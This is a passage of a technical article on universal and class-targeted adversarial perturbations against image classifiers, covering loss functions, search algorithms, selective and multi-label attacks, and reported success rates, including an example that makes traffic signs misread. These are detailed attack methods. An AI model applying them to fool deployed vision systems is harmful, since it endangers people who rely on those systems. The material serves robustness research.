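# Universal adversarial perturbations and class-level patterns in neural networks

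## What universal and class-level patterns are

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a neural network misclassify most inputs it is added to. The best-studied kind is a faint pattern of pixel changes. Someone computes the pattern once, for one network, and can then add it to many photographs. The altered photographs look ordinary to people, though perhaps slightly grainy. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that such patterns exist for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Using one pattern for each of six networks, they changed the predicted label on 78% to 94% of the images they tested.

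A class-level pattern is any single input pattern, faint or plainly visible, that pushes inputs of other classes toward one target class. Whoever computes the pattern can choose that class in advance. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021) pasted sets of pixels covering 5% of the picture onto images from other classes. On average, the network assigned these altered images to the target class about 60% as often as it correctly labelled genuine images of that class.

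An attacker can use a pattern that makes a network classify nearly every photograph as "sea lion". Researchers disagree about whether such a pattern also carries information about what the network learned from pictures of sea lions.

### Classifiers, gradients and boundaries

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values as one long list $x$ and computes a raw score $L_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class $i$. It predicts the class with the highest logit, $\hat k(x)=\arg\max_i L_i(x)$. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between logits.

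Training adjusts the network's weights so that its predictions match the labels better. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and optimises the input, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which a chosen logit rises as that pixel gets brighter. Following the gradient moves the image toward the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction switches from one class to another. The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets it at a right angle.

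The pattern $v$ has to be limited in size, because an unlimited change could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a sea lion. Most work uses one of two norm bounds. The first caps the largest change to any pixel, $\|v\|_\infty=\max_i|v_i|\le\varepsilon$. The second caps the Euclidean length of the whole pattern, $\|v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\le\varepsilon$, which allows larger changes at a few pixels if the rest change very little. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the caps at 10 and 2,000, respectively, for pixel values from 0 to 255. The average image in their test set had norms of about 250 and 50,000, so each cap was about 4% of the corresponding norm.

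### One image or most images

An image-specific perturbation is a change computed for one input, with no expectation that it will work on others. A universal perturbation has to serve for most inputs at once. Either kind can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the label has to be a chosen class $t$. With the same norm bound on the perturbation throughout, the conditions are these:

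| | Untargeted | Targeted at class $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Image-specific change $r(x)$ | $\hat k(x+r(x))\neq\hat k(x)$ for the given $x$ | $\hat k(x+r(x))=t$ for the given $x$ |
| Universal change $v$ | $\Pr_x[\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)]\ge 1-\delta$ | $\Pr_x[\hat k(x+v)=t]\ge 1-\delta$ |

Here $\delta$ is the share of failures the attacker will accept. The only formal difference between the two rows is that $r$ may depend on $x$ and $v$ may not. In practice, an attacker using image-specific perturbations has to run a new optimisation for each photograph, normally with access to the network, whereas an attacker with a universal perturbation only has to add the same $v$ to each one.

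Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) say in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural cutoff for the success rate a pattern needs to count as universal, and that it depends on context. It is probably best to treat universality as a matter of degree and look at the rates themselves.

### Two ways to count successes

The fooling ratio is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the pattern is applied. It remains the usual measure for untargeted attacks, and *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) is one example of a paper that uses it. The targeted success rate is the share of inputs that the network assigns to the target class when the pattern is applied.

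The fooling ratio and the targeted success rate can differ widely. Suppose a pattern aimed at "bird" is added to 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, all of which the network labeled correctly before. Of the 900 images without a bird, the network now labels 300 as "bird", gives 400 some other wrong label and still labels 200 correctly. Of the 100 bird images, 90 keep their label and 10 change. The fooling ratio is then 710 out of 1,000, or 71%, and the targeted success rate is 300 out of 900, or 33%.

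The count uses only the 900 images that are not birds because including the birds would raise the rate to 390 out of 1,000, or 39%, and the extra six points would come from birds that the network labels as birds. Even a pattern of all zeros, which does nothing, would score 10% if the birds were included. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) therefore leaves images of the target class out of its formula, whereas Park and colleagues' definition includes them. The choice shifts the result by at most a tenth of a percentage point with 1,000 equally common classes, but can shift it by ten points with ten classes.

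Fooling ratios can mislead in a similar way. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar image recognition, defines the ratio as the share of correctly classified images that the network gets wrong after the attack. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, describe it as the share of all images that are misclassified. Taken literally, that definition includes mistakes the network would make without the pattern. The three ImageNet networks that Sun and colleagues tested mislabelled 27% to 31% of unaltered images, so the all-zero pattern would have a fooling ratio above 25% under this definition.

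The two rates can differ even more for a real pattern than for the invented one. Zhang and colleagues computed a "sea lion" pattern on AlexNet, an early image network. It fooled AlexNet on 90% of images and made it label 50% "sea lion". When they added the same pattern to images for a different network, GoogLeNet, it still fooled that network on 55% of them, but GoogLeNet labeled only 0.01% "sea lion", a tenth of the rate expected from picking among the thousand classes at random. The pattern is therefore very unlikely to mean something similar to both networks, although someone who saw only the 55% figure might conclude that it does.

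Targeted patterns often succeed at high rates on the network they were computed for. Sun and colleagues measured success rates from 58% to nearly 100% across seven networks before applying their defence.

### A linear example

The simplest classifier in which one pattern can work on every image is a linear one. Suppose it sorts grey pictures of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, into cats and dogs. Subtract the cat logit from the dog logit to get a score difference

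$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b,$$

where $w$ holds, for each pixel, the dog weight minus the cat weight. The network predicts "dog" when $s(x)$ is positive. Let every entry of $w$ be either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and allow a change of 0.03 per pixel.

The best pattern brightens each pixel that has a positive weight difference and darkens each pixel that has a negative one, so $v_i=0.03\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Every pixel then contributes $0.01\times0.03=0.0003$ in the same direction, and

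$$s(x+v)-s(x)=w\cdot v=10{,}000\times0.0003=3.$$

The shift is 3 for every image $x$, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or pure white. If a cat picture has a score difference of $-2$, the softmax gives "dog" a 12% probability. The shift raises the difference to $+1$ and the probability to 73%.

If a coin toss decides the sign of each pixel's change instead, the contributions are still 0.0003 in size, but they mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a typical size of $0.0003\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.03$. The two patterns have the same largest pixel change and the same Euclidean length, but the random one typically has a hundredth of the effect.

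Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the general version of this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of $n$ inputs changes by $\varepsilon$ and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon mn$. The largest change to any pixel stays at $\varepsilon$, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the matched pattern would shift the score by only 0.03.

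The targeted success rate can also be higher than the fooling ratio, as this example shows. The pattern moves every picture toward "dog", so it can never turn a dog into a cat. If half the pictures start out as "dog", the fooling ratio cannot exceed 50%, even when the targeted success rate on the cats is 100%.

In the linear case, the gradient of the score difference is $w$ at every image, so an attacker who computed a separate perturbation for each cat would get the same pattern every time. The classifier also uses only $w$ to tell dogs from cats, so the attack direction is the same as the class evidence in this model.

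A pattern that pushes a model toward a class may not be recognizable to people. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. They then changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, following the signs of the model's weights for one digit and reversing them for the other. This raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of signs was optimal for the attack, but a human observer could not readily see that it was related to 3s and 7s.

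The classifier uses $w$ as evidence, but $w$ may also be poor evidence about dogs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers a case where the true rule and the learned rule are both linear but their weight vectors point in quite different directions. For some inputs, a perturbation will then flip the prediction without changing the true answer.

In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so a calculation this short can't guarantee that a shared direction exists. But there is good experimental evidence that many images share directions in which they are vulnerable. On CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, random patterns of Euclidean length 2,000 changed 10% of labels, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal pattern of the same length changed 85%. They argue that if the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best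 universal pattern would need to be about as long as a random one. These results don't show whether the network uses the shared directions to recognise anything.

### Class feature, weakness, or both

The usual vocabulary for that question comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, and call it useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A robust feature stays positively correlated with the label even after the worst change that the norm bound allows. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation.

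Robustness in this sense depends on the bound on the perturbation. Suppose that in the linear example $s(x)$ averages $+2$ on dogs and $-2$ on cats. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 can shift every score by 3 in the wrong direction, which reverses the signs of the averages and makes the score a non-robust feature. If the limit is 0.01 per pixel, the largest shift is 1, so the averages keep their signs and the score is robust.

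One interpretation is that a successful pattern contains a class feature. Zhang and colleagues hold this view of targeted universal perturbations. They found that the logits of a perturbed image followed those of the pattern far more closely than those of the original photograph, and concluded that the images behave like noise added to the pattern.

A second interpretation is that the pattern exploits a weakness that has little to do with the class. Zhao and colleagues interpret universal perturbations this way, saying that they explore regions of the input space that the network has not learned. They contrast these perturbations with their own pasted patterns, whose pixels come from a natural image or a plain white one, and which they regard as well learned. But both kinds of search reward whatever raises the target class's score, so the difference in method does not by itself show that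 only the pasted patterns reflect what the network has learned.

There is better evidence that pure weaknesses exist, though it comes from image-specific perturbations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call perturbations "adversarial bugs" if they exploit weaknesses specific to one set of trained weights. They deliberately built perturbed images that did not fool retrained copies of the same network. After the small crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86% of these images went back to their correct label, whereas ordinary perturbed images kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum. A universal pattern works on thousands of images, so it cannot depend on the peculiarities of a single image, but it could still depend on those of a single network.

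The third reading is that the pattern is both at once. A non-robust feature fits this reading by definition, since it is real evidence about the class that an attacker can easily forge. Ilyas and colleagues argue that much adversarial vulnerability comes from such features. Part of their evidence is that new networks can learn the classes from these features alone, though they explicitly allow for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the name, arguing that if these features were as useful as natural image features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them.

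A high targeted success rate is consistent with all three readings. The linear classifier's score shifts by 3 whether training put the weight on the shape of a dog's muzzle or on a coincidental feature of the training photographs.

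## Choosing which errors the pattern must cause

Anyone computing a pattern must first decide which errors it should cause: any wrong label, one chosen label, or wrong labels for some classes of image but not others. The search then optimizes for only those errors, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which errors they were.

### The 2017 algorithm

The first algorithm for universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented at a computer-vision conference in 2017, accepts any wrong label. It starts with a blank pattern, $v=0$, and goes through a set of images one at a time:

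1. Add the current pattern to image $x_i$. If the network's label has already changed, go on to the next image.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra push that changes the label:
$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad \hat k(x_i+v+r)\neq\hat k(x_i).$$
3. Add the push to the pattern. If the sum exceeds the norm bound, project it back, which means replacing it with the nearest pattern that respects the bound.
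4. After a full pass, measure the fooling ratio on the set. Stop if it is high enough, and otherwise start another pass.

Solving step 2 exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use an approximation called DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image. For each rival class, DeepFool divides the gap between the predicted class's logit and the rival's by the length of that gap's gradient. This gives roughly the distance to the boundary with that rival. Suppose the network labels a picture "dog", and the logit for "cat" is 2 lower and the logit for "fox" is 1 lower. If the gradient lengths are 0.02 for the cat gap and 0.005 for the fox gap, the distances are 100 and 200. DeepFool then pushes the picture toward "cat" because its boundary is closer, even though "fox" has the higher logit.

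The projection in step 3 depends on the norm. If the change to each pixel is capped at 10, the projection clips larger changes to 10. If the pattern's Euclidean length is capped, the projection scales the whole pattern down evenly when it exceeds the cap. Both kinds of projection can undo part of the latest push, and a push that changes one image's label can return another image to its old label, so the algorithm needs several passes.

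Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and then tested each pattern on 50,000 new images. The fooling ratios on the new images were:

| Network | Largest pixel change 10 | Euclidean length 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
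| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The fooling ratio on new images was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the ratio on the images used for the search, so the patterns hardly overfitted. With only 500 images, the search still found a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Those 500 images covered at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the search used no examples from the rest.

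The algorithm looks for one pattern within the bound that works, but there are evidently many. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images into five different orders, they got five different patterns for GoogLeNet. The cosine similarity between any two of them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.1.

Researchers still use this loop outside image recognition. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) applies it, with DeepFool, to networks that identify radio transmitters by their signals. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) applies it to a system that detects network intrusions, but replaces DeepFool with a fixed-length gradient step and stops after a fixed number of passes. A fixed-length step takes less computation,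 but it may overshoot the boundary or fall short of it.

### Dominant labels

The algorithm accepts any wrong label, but the resulting errors are spread very unevenly across labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received under the pattern. The graph split into separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows led to a single label. They call these the dominant labels and suggest that such labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

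The procedure may add to the effect because DeepFool measures distances from the image with the current pattern already on it. Once the pattern has moved many images toward some label, the boundary with that label is more likely to be the nearest one for the next image. If it is, the next update will move the pattern further toward the same label.

*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes later research that found a similar concentration, with most images receiving the same label under an untargeted pattern. An untargeted pattern can therefore work as a class-level pattern even though nobody selected the class in advance.

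### Aiming at one class

Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, kept the one-image-at-a-time loop but changed how each image updates the perturbation. If the network does not yet put an image in the target class, their method takes one gradient step toward that class. It keeps the step only if the network then puts the image in that class.

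Tests covered three randomly chosen ImageNet classes on three networks, with patterns about 6% as long as an average image. The success rates on new images ranged from 29% for "broccoli" on VGG-16 to 74% for "stone wall" on ResNet-50. At 8%, they ranged from 59% to 91%. Random patterns of the same lengths succeeded less than 1% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the rates exceeded 80% at a length of 5%. Those rates include pictures of the target class itself, which raises them slightly.

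This loop throws away every step that falls short of the target class, even if the step was in a useful direction. It also handles images one by one, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle. Mini-batch gradient descent avoids both problems. The attacker chooses a loss $\ell_t$, a number that falls as the network's output gets closer to the desired error, and looks for the pattern with the lowest average loss:

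$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_t(x+v)\big].$$

At each step, the computer draws a small random batch $B$ of $m$ images, averages their gradients and moves the pattern in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$v\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(v-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla_v\,\ell_t(x+v)\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ projects the pattern back into the norm bound. An image still far from the target class now contributes to the direction of the step, even if the step does not move it across the boundary.

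Zhang and colleagues computed their "sea lion" patterns this way. They used 1,000 steps, batches of 32 images and Adam, a standard rule that adapts the step size for each pixel. Their published procedure ends each step by rescaling the whole pattern so that its largest pixel change equals the cap. Clipping would reduce only the changes that exceed the cap and let many more pixels reach it, so the two methods can produce different patterns under the same cap.

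With the same cap of 10 and an untargeted loss, Zhang and colleagues raised the fooling ratio from the 2017 algorithm's 78.3% to 94.3% on VGG-16, and from 84.0% to 90.1% on ResNet-152. They deliberately let a dominant class emerge from the search.

### What the loss rewards

The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy, which for target class $t$ is minus the logarithm of the target's probability:

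$$\ell_{CE}=-\log\frac{e^{L_t}}{\sum_i e^{L_i}}.$$

Cross-entropy loss for the target class depends on every logit, so lowering it means raising the target's logit and pushing down all the others, the most probable ones hardest. Zhang and colleagues argue that this acts on too many logits at once and lowers success rates. The simplest alternative is the target-logit loss, $\ell_L=-L_t$, which depends only on the target's logit. But it has no stopping point, so the search keeps raising that logit for images that the network already misclassifies as intended.

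A clamped loss adds a stopping point:

$$\ell_{C}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}L_i-L_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the strongest rival's logit minus the target's, so it is negative when the target is ahead. Once the target leads by more than $\kappa$, the loss stays at $-\kappa$ and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of this loss. In the first, the gradient raises the target's logit and lowers the strongest rival's. The second has the same value but blocks the gradient through the rival's logit, which then only helps determine when the updates stop.

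An invented example shows the differences. The target is "sea lion", $\kappa=5$, and three images have the logits below under the current pattern. The "pull" is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the sea lion logit, which determines how much the image affects the next step.

| Logits (dog, cat, sea lion) | Cross-entropy | Plain target logit | Clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 9, 4 | loss 8.05, pull 1.00 | loss −4, pull 1 | loss 8, pull 1 |
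| 8, 5, 10 | loss 0.13, pull 0.12 | loss −10, pull 1 | loss −2, pull 1 |
| 8, 5, 15 | loss 0.001, pull 0.001 | loss −15, pull 1 | loss −5, pull 0 |

For the first image, the clamped loss is $\max(12-4,-5)=8$. For the third, it is $\max(8-15,-5)=-5$, so the image contributes nothing to the average gradient. The plain loss gives the third image as much weight as the first, even though the network already classifies it as a sea lion by 7 points. Cross-entropy gives almost no weight to the second image, which is only 2 points past the boundary. The clamped loss keeps increasing that lead until it reaches 5, and the extra margin may help on new images that the pattern affects a little less.

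In the ablation by Zhang and colleagues, a comparison that changes only the loss, neither clamped version was best everywhere. They ran each loss five times with "sea lion" as the target. The average targeted success rates, with standard deviations, were:

| Network | Plain target logit | Clamped, target and rival | Clamped, target only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.1% ± 1.1 | 57.6% ± 1.4 | 49.4% ± 1.2 |
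| GoogLeNet | 56.9% ± 1.1 | 57.9% ± 2.3 | 58.4% ± 2.2 |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% ± 0.6 | 80.3% ± 0.5 | 82.8% ± 0.7 |
| VGG-19 | 73.1% ± 0.8 | 75.5% ± 0.6 | 72.3% ± 2.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.1% ± 0.4 | 71.4% ± 0.5 | 70.6% ± 2.1 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the target-only version is generally the best, and it did have the highest fooling ratio on all five networks. On ResNet-152, for example, it reached 81.3%, against 78.2% for cross-entropy. But a targeted pattern is meant to produce the target label, and the version that also lowers the rival did that more often on three of the five networks. Several of the gaps are within the variation between runs. The clearest gap is on AlexNet, where lowering the rival helped by eight points.

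Weng and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with eight target classes and three networks. On ImageNet photographs, the average targeted success rate was 78.1% for the clamped loss, 76.6% for cross-entropy, and 76.7% for a variant of cross-entropy that also takes the clean image into account. On VGG-16, the clamped loss was the worst of the three by about a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem right to object to cross-entropy, but using it lowers the average success rate only slightly.

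These losses also produce similar patterns. Weng and colleagues fed patterns for the target "goose" into a separate network and compared the logits. The correlations were about 0.9 between patterns made for the same original network with different losses, and much lower between patterns made for different original networks. The attacker's choice of original network matters more than their choice among these losses.

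Untargeted losses differ more, with average fooling ratios from 88% to 96% on the same three networks. The best was a cosine loss, which needs no labels and makes the logits with the pattern point in a different direction from the logits without it. The worst took each image's least likely class as its target. Every image must then move a long way, and the required move differs between images, but a single pattern moves them all the same way. Minimising the probability of the original label, which lets each image cross whichever boundary is closest, reached 94%.

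### Fooling some classes and sparing others

A pattern that disrupts every class is easy to notice. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) looked for patterns that make a network misclassify images from only certain classes, called source classes. They first found that computing the pattern from source-class images alone is not enough. When they tried this with five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another collection of small pictures, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on those five classes, but also by 54 points on the other 95. A pattern that harms a class may therefore have little to do with that class in particular.

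To get a selective pattern, they added a second term to the loss:

$$\ell=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{source}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{other}}.$$

The first term is a clamped loss that reaches zero once a source image has the wrong label. The second is cross-entropy with the original label, which penalises the pattern for disturbing other images. Half of each batch comes from the source classes and half from the rest. This gave accuracy drops of 49 and 17 points. With random batches, only one image in 20 came from a source class, and the drops shrank to 8 and 2 points because the second term outweighed the first. Multiplying the first term by 19 made up for most of the difference.

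Selectivity varies a lot from class to class. With a cap of 15 on ImageNet, a pattern aimed at three kinds of aircraft lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on them by 79 points and on all other classes by 16. On VGG-16, a pattern aimed at a group of space objects was hardly selective, lowering accuracy on them by 20 points and on all other classes by 18.5.

*Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) aims to change the label of images from one chosen source class to one chosen target label, while all other images keep theirs. The loss for a source image has two clamped parts. One pushes the original label out of first place, and the other puts the target label there with a margin. Across ten source–target pairs on ImageNet, the patterns moved around 75% of source images and about 16% of all other images to the target label.

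The pattern is less selective than it looks from those percentages, because the groups differ greatly in size. The ImageNet test set has 50 images of the source class and 49,950 others. The pattern causes the intended error on about 38 source images, but it also moves about 8,000 others to the target label, roughly 200 for each intended error. The method worked much better on German traffic signs, which have 43 classes and look very similar within each class. One pattern caused every image of a sign ending an earlier restriction to be labeled as the end of a no-passing zone, and on VGG-16 only 1.1% of other images got that label.

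Benz and colleagues also varied the weight $\alpha$ on the term that protects other images. In their ImageNet test on ResNet-50, the results were:

| Weight on sparing other images | Source images sent to the target label | Other images sent there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 94% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 90% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% |

A weight of 2 looks like the best compromise here. Compared with a weight of 1, it lowers success on the source class by four percentage points, or two images out of 50, but more than halves the unintended errors. Benz and colleagues found that as they raised the clamping margin, success on the source class levelled off, but unintended errors kept growing almost in proportion to the margin.

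### Switching labels in multi-label models

A multi-label model can report several things in one picture, such as a road, a person and a vehicle. It decides yes or no separately for each label, so an attack can remove "person" without adding another label. An attacker may want to switch any set of labels and leave the others unchanged. With 25 labels, there are more than 53,000 possible sets of five, too many to run a separate search for each one.

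For a chosen set $\Omega$ of labels, Mahmood and Elhamifar, in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025), write the objective as

$$\max_u\ \sum_{k\in\Omega}H_k(u)-\gamma\sum_{q\notin\Omega}R_q(u).$$

$H_k$ is the average loss on label $k$, so raising it makes the model get that label wrong. $R_q$ is a penalty that applies when the logit of a label outside the set changes sign, which flips the model's prediction for that label.

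Adding up patterns computed separately for each label works poorly when several labels must change at once. On OpenImages, a large photograph collection, patterns for single labels succeeded on 97.6% of images. Sums of two succeeded on 29.6%, sums of three on 6.3%, and sums of ten on none. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that even the best weighted sum did poorly, because the available combinations did not include a region where all the chosen labels flip.

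To make the patterns work when added together, the method mixes in random amounts of the other labels' patterns while computing the pattern for one label. The combination must still flip that label and leave unchanged any label whose pattern is not in the mix. Patterns computed this way succeeded on 95.8% of images for two labels and 95.2% for twenty. The successful attacks also flipped 0.8% and 1.7% of the remaining labels, respectively. A separate search for each set of labels did only slightly better, succeeding on 97.9% and 96.8% of images.

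The single-label patterns from the ordinary search thus did not control their labels independently, even though each worked very well alone. The search produced approximately independent patterns only when its objective required independence. Real labels also tend to occur together, which limits how precise any such pattern can be. In a test with single labels, doubling the weight on the penalty reduced unwanted flips from 6.5% to 4.4%, but also lowered the success rate from 99% to 93%.

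### Generators, formulas and searches without gradients

All of these searches need the network's gradients and images, and each run produces only one pattern. Other methods relax one of these limits but have other drawbacks.

A generator is a second neural network that turns random numbers into patterns. The attacker scales its output to the norm bound, adds it to images, and uses the attacked network's gradients to adjust the generator's weights. Once trained, the generator can produce many patterns almost instantly. A method called NAG also encourages variety by favouring patterns that produce different internal responses to the same image. The drawback of using a generator is that the attacker has to design and train a second network.

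Weng and colleagues compared directly optimising a single fixed pattern with training a generator that is shared across images but computes a different change for each one. With the advantage of adapting to each image, the generator reached a best average fooling ratio of 99%, compared with 96% for the fixed pattern. It was worse at making the network predict a chosen class, with success rates of 69% to 72% depending on the loss, compared with 77% to 78% for the fixed pattern. These results give little reason to prefer a generator for a targeted pattern on a network that the attacker can access.

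Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, did without both images and repeated steps. They removed the network's non-linear operations, so that what remained was a linear classifier $Ux+b$ like the cat-and-dog example, with one row of weights $u_i$ per class. The pattern that pushes images away from class $j$ then has a formula:

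$$v_j=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j}u_i-u_j\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. It takes seconds to compute, but it needs the network's weights, and the attacker has to know each image's class to pick the right pattern. On five ImageNet networks it fooled 34% to 52% of images, compared with 8% to 10% for random patterns.

Gupta and colleagues also measured where the losses come from. On VGG-16, an image-specific attack aimed at the nearest rival class succeeded on 99% of images. Aiming away from the current class instead of toward the nearest rival lowered the rate to 96%. Using the linear version of the network lowered it to 46%, so most of the formula's loss comes from leaving out the non-linear part of the network.

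*On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) presents a formula-based method that keeps more of this information, for networks that recover messages from noisy signals. It collects a smoothed gradient for each of many signals and computes one shared direction from them, whereas the ordinary search recomputes and averages gradients at every step. The new method still needs sample data, unlike Gupta and colleagues' formula.

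Data-free methods also compute the pattern in repeated steps, but without images. The earliest, Fast Feature Fool, looks for a pattern that activates every layer of the network as strongly as possible when it is the only input. The theory is that this activity will also overwhelm the network's response to a real image. Zhang and colleagues list its fooling ratios as 47% on VGG-16 and 44% on VGG-19. A successor that adds random noise with the brightness statistics of real photographs reached 63% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues' own untargeted patterns, computed with ImageNet images, reached 94% and 95%. The data-free losses also don't include a class, so the attacker cannot choose which class the network will predict. Someone without the training set can often do better with unrelated photographs.

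A search without gradients needs only the network's outputs. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of 50 patterns, favours the better ones, and creates new patterns by mixing their pixels and randomly changing a few. The score of a pattern $v$ is

$$\Gamma(v)-\lambda\max(0,\|v\|-\varepsilon),$$

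where $\Gamma$ is the misclassification rate. A pattern over the size limit $\varepsilon$ loses points but stays in the running, and the limit tightens as the search goes on. After 64 generations on GoogLeNet, the pattern lowered that network's accuracy from 70% to 41%. The same pattern lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to 31%, and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 81% to 58%.

This took about 200,000 evaluations of the network, at 50 patterns and 64 images per generation. It is unclear whether the search found a particularly harmful direction. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the misclassification rate was already 52% in the first generation, when the patterns were close to random, and rose only to 55% by the last. The search mostly made the pattern smaller. Comparing the final pattern with random noise of the same size would show how much the search had added.

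### Choosing an objective and spotting a bad one

An untargeted loss is the better choice for measuring how easily a network can be disrupted, because any requirement about the label can only make the task harder. The cosine loss is a good default if gradients are available. An objective for studying what a network has learned about a class should specify that class, and either cross-entropy or a clamped loss will do. Trying several target classes is more important than trying several losses. Hirano and Takemoto's success rate on VGG-16 was 58% for "golf ball" and 29% for "broccoli" with the same method and pattern length, a far bigger difference than Weng and colleagues found between targeted losses. Zhang and colleagues' ablation used "sea lion" as its only target, so it can't show whether the ranking of losses would hold for other classes.

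Studying a particular confusion, such as one traffic sign for another, requires an objective with a source class and a term that discourages errors on other images. The evaluation should report the number of unintended errors as well as their rate, because even a low rate across a large group of other images can produce more unintended errors than intended ones.

If a pattern meant to be selective sends nearly every image to the target label, the sparing term is missing or too weak. When Benz and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10, 98.7% of the images that should have kept their labels were classified as the target. If neither these images nor the source images change label, as happened when Benz and colleagues used a weight of 10, the sparing term is too strong or the batches contain too few source images.

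If the loss keeps falling but the success rate doesn't rise, the optimizer is usually lowering the loss on images that the network already classifies as the target. In the invented example, raising the third image's sea lion logit from 15 to 18 lowers the average of the plain target-logit loss by 1 but changes no prediction. Clamping the loss limits how far it can fall on such images.

A high fooling ratio with a much lower targeted success rate means that the pattern often changes the network's prediction, but much less often to the target class. Zhang and colleagues' target-only loss had this problem on AlexNet, and the version that also lowers the score of the strongest rival class narrowed the gap between the two rates by about eight points.

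An untargeted search on the same network is also useful because it shows which labels dominate. If the target class is among them, a targeted pattern may succeed partly because the network readily assigns that label to any disturbed image, so the success rate is weaker evidence that the pattern contains features of the class.

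## Choosing which changes to the input are allowed

A pattern's appearance depends mostly on its constraint, the rule about which changes to the input the search may make. Under different constraints, searches for a high target-class probability have produced faint textures, bright stickers, and scattered pixels taken from a photograph.

One formula describes several of these constraints. Take a second picture $p$ and a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1, and mix the picture with the original image $x$:

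$$\tilde x=m*p+(1-m)*x,$$

where $*$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 1 comes entirely from $p$, and a pixel with a value of 0 stays as it was. To make a sticker, an attacker fixes the mask and optimises the picture inside it. Zhao and colleagues fix the picture and optimise the mask. Faint noise doesn't fit the formula, because it adds a small amount to every pixel and replaces none.

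### Faint noise over the whole image

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, contains 150,528 brightness values. If each value can change by at most 10, changing a small group of pixels has little effect, so the search has to spread changes over the whole picture. This cap does not favour outlines and solid shapes over fine texture.

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, kept this cap but used an unusual objective. They looked for a pattern $v$ that gives nearly the same logits with a photograph behind it as it gives alone:

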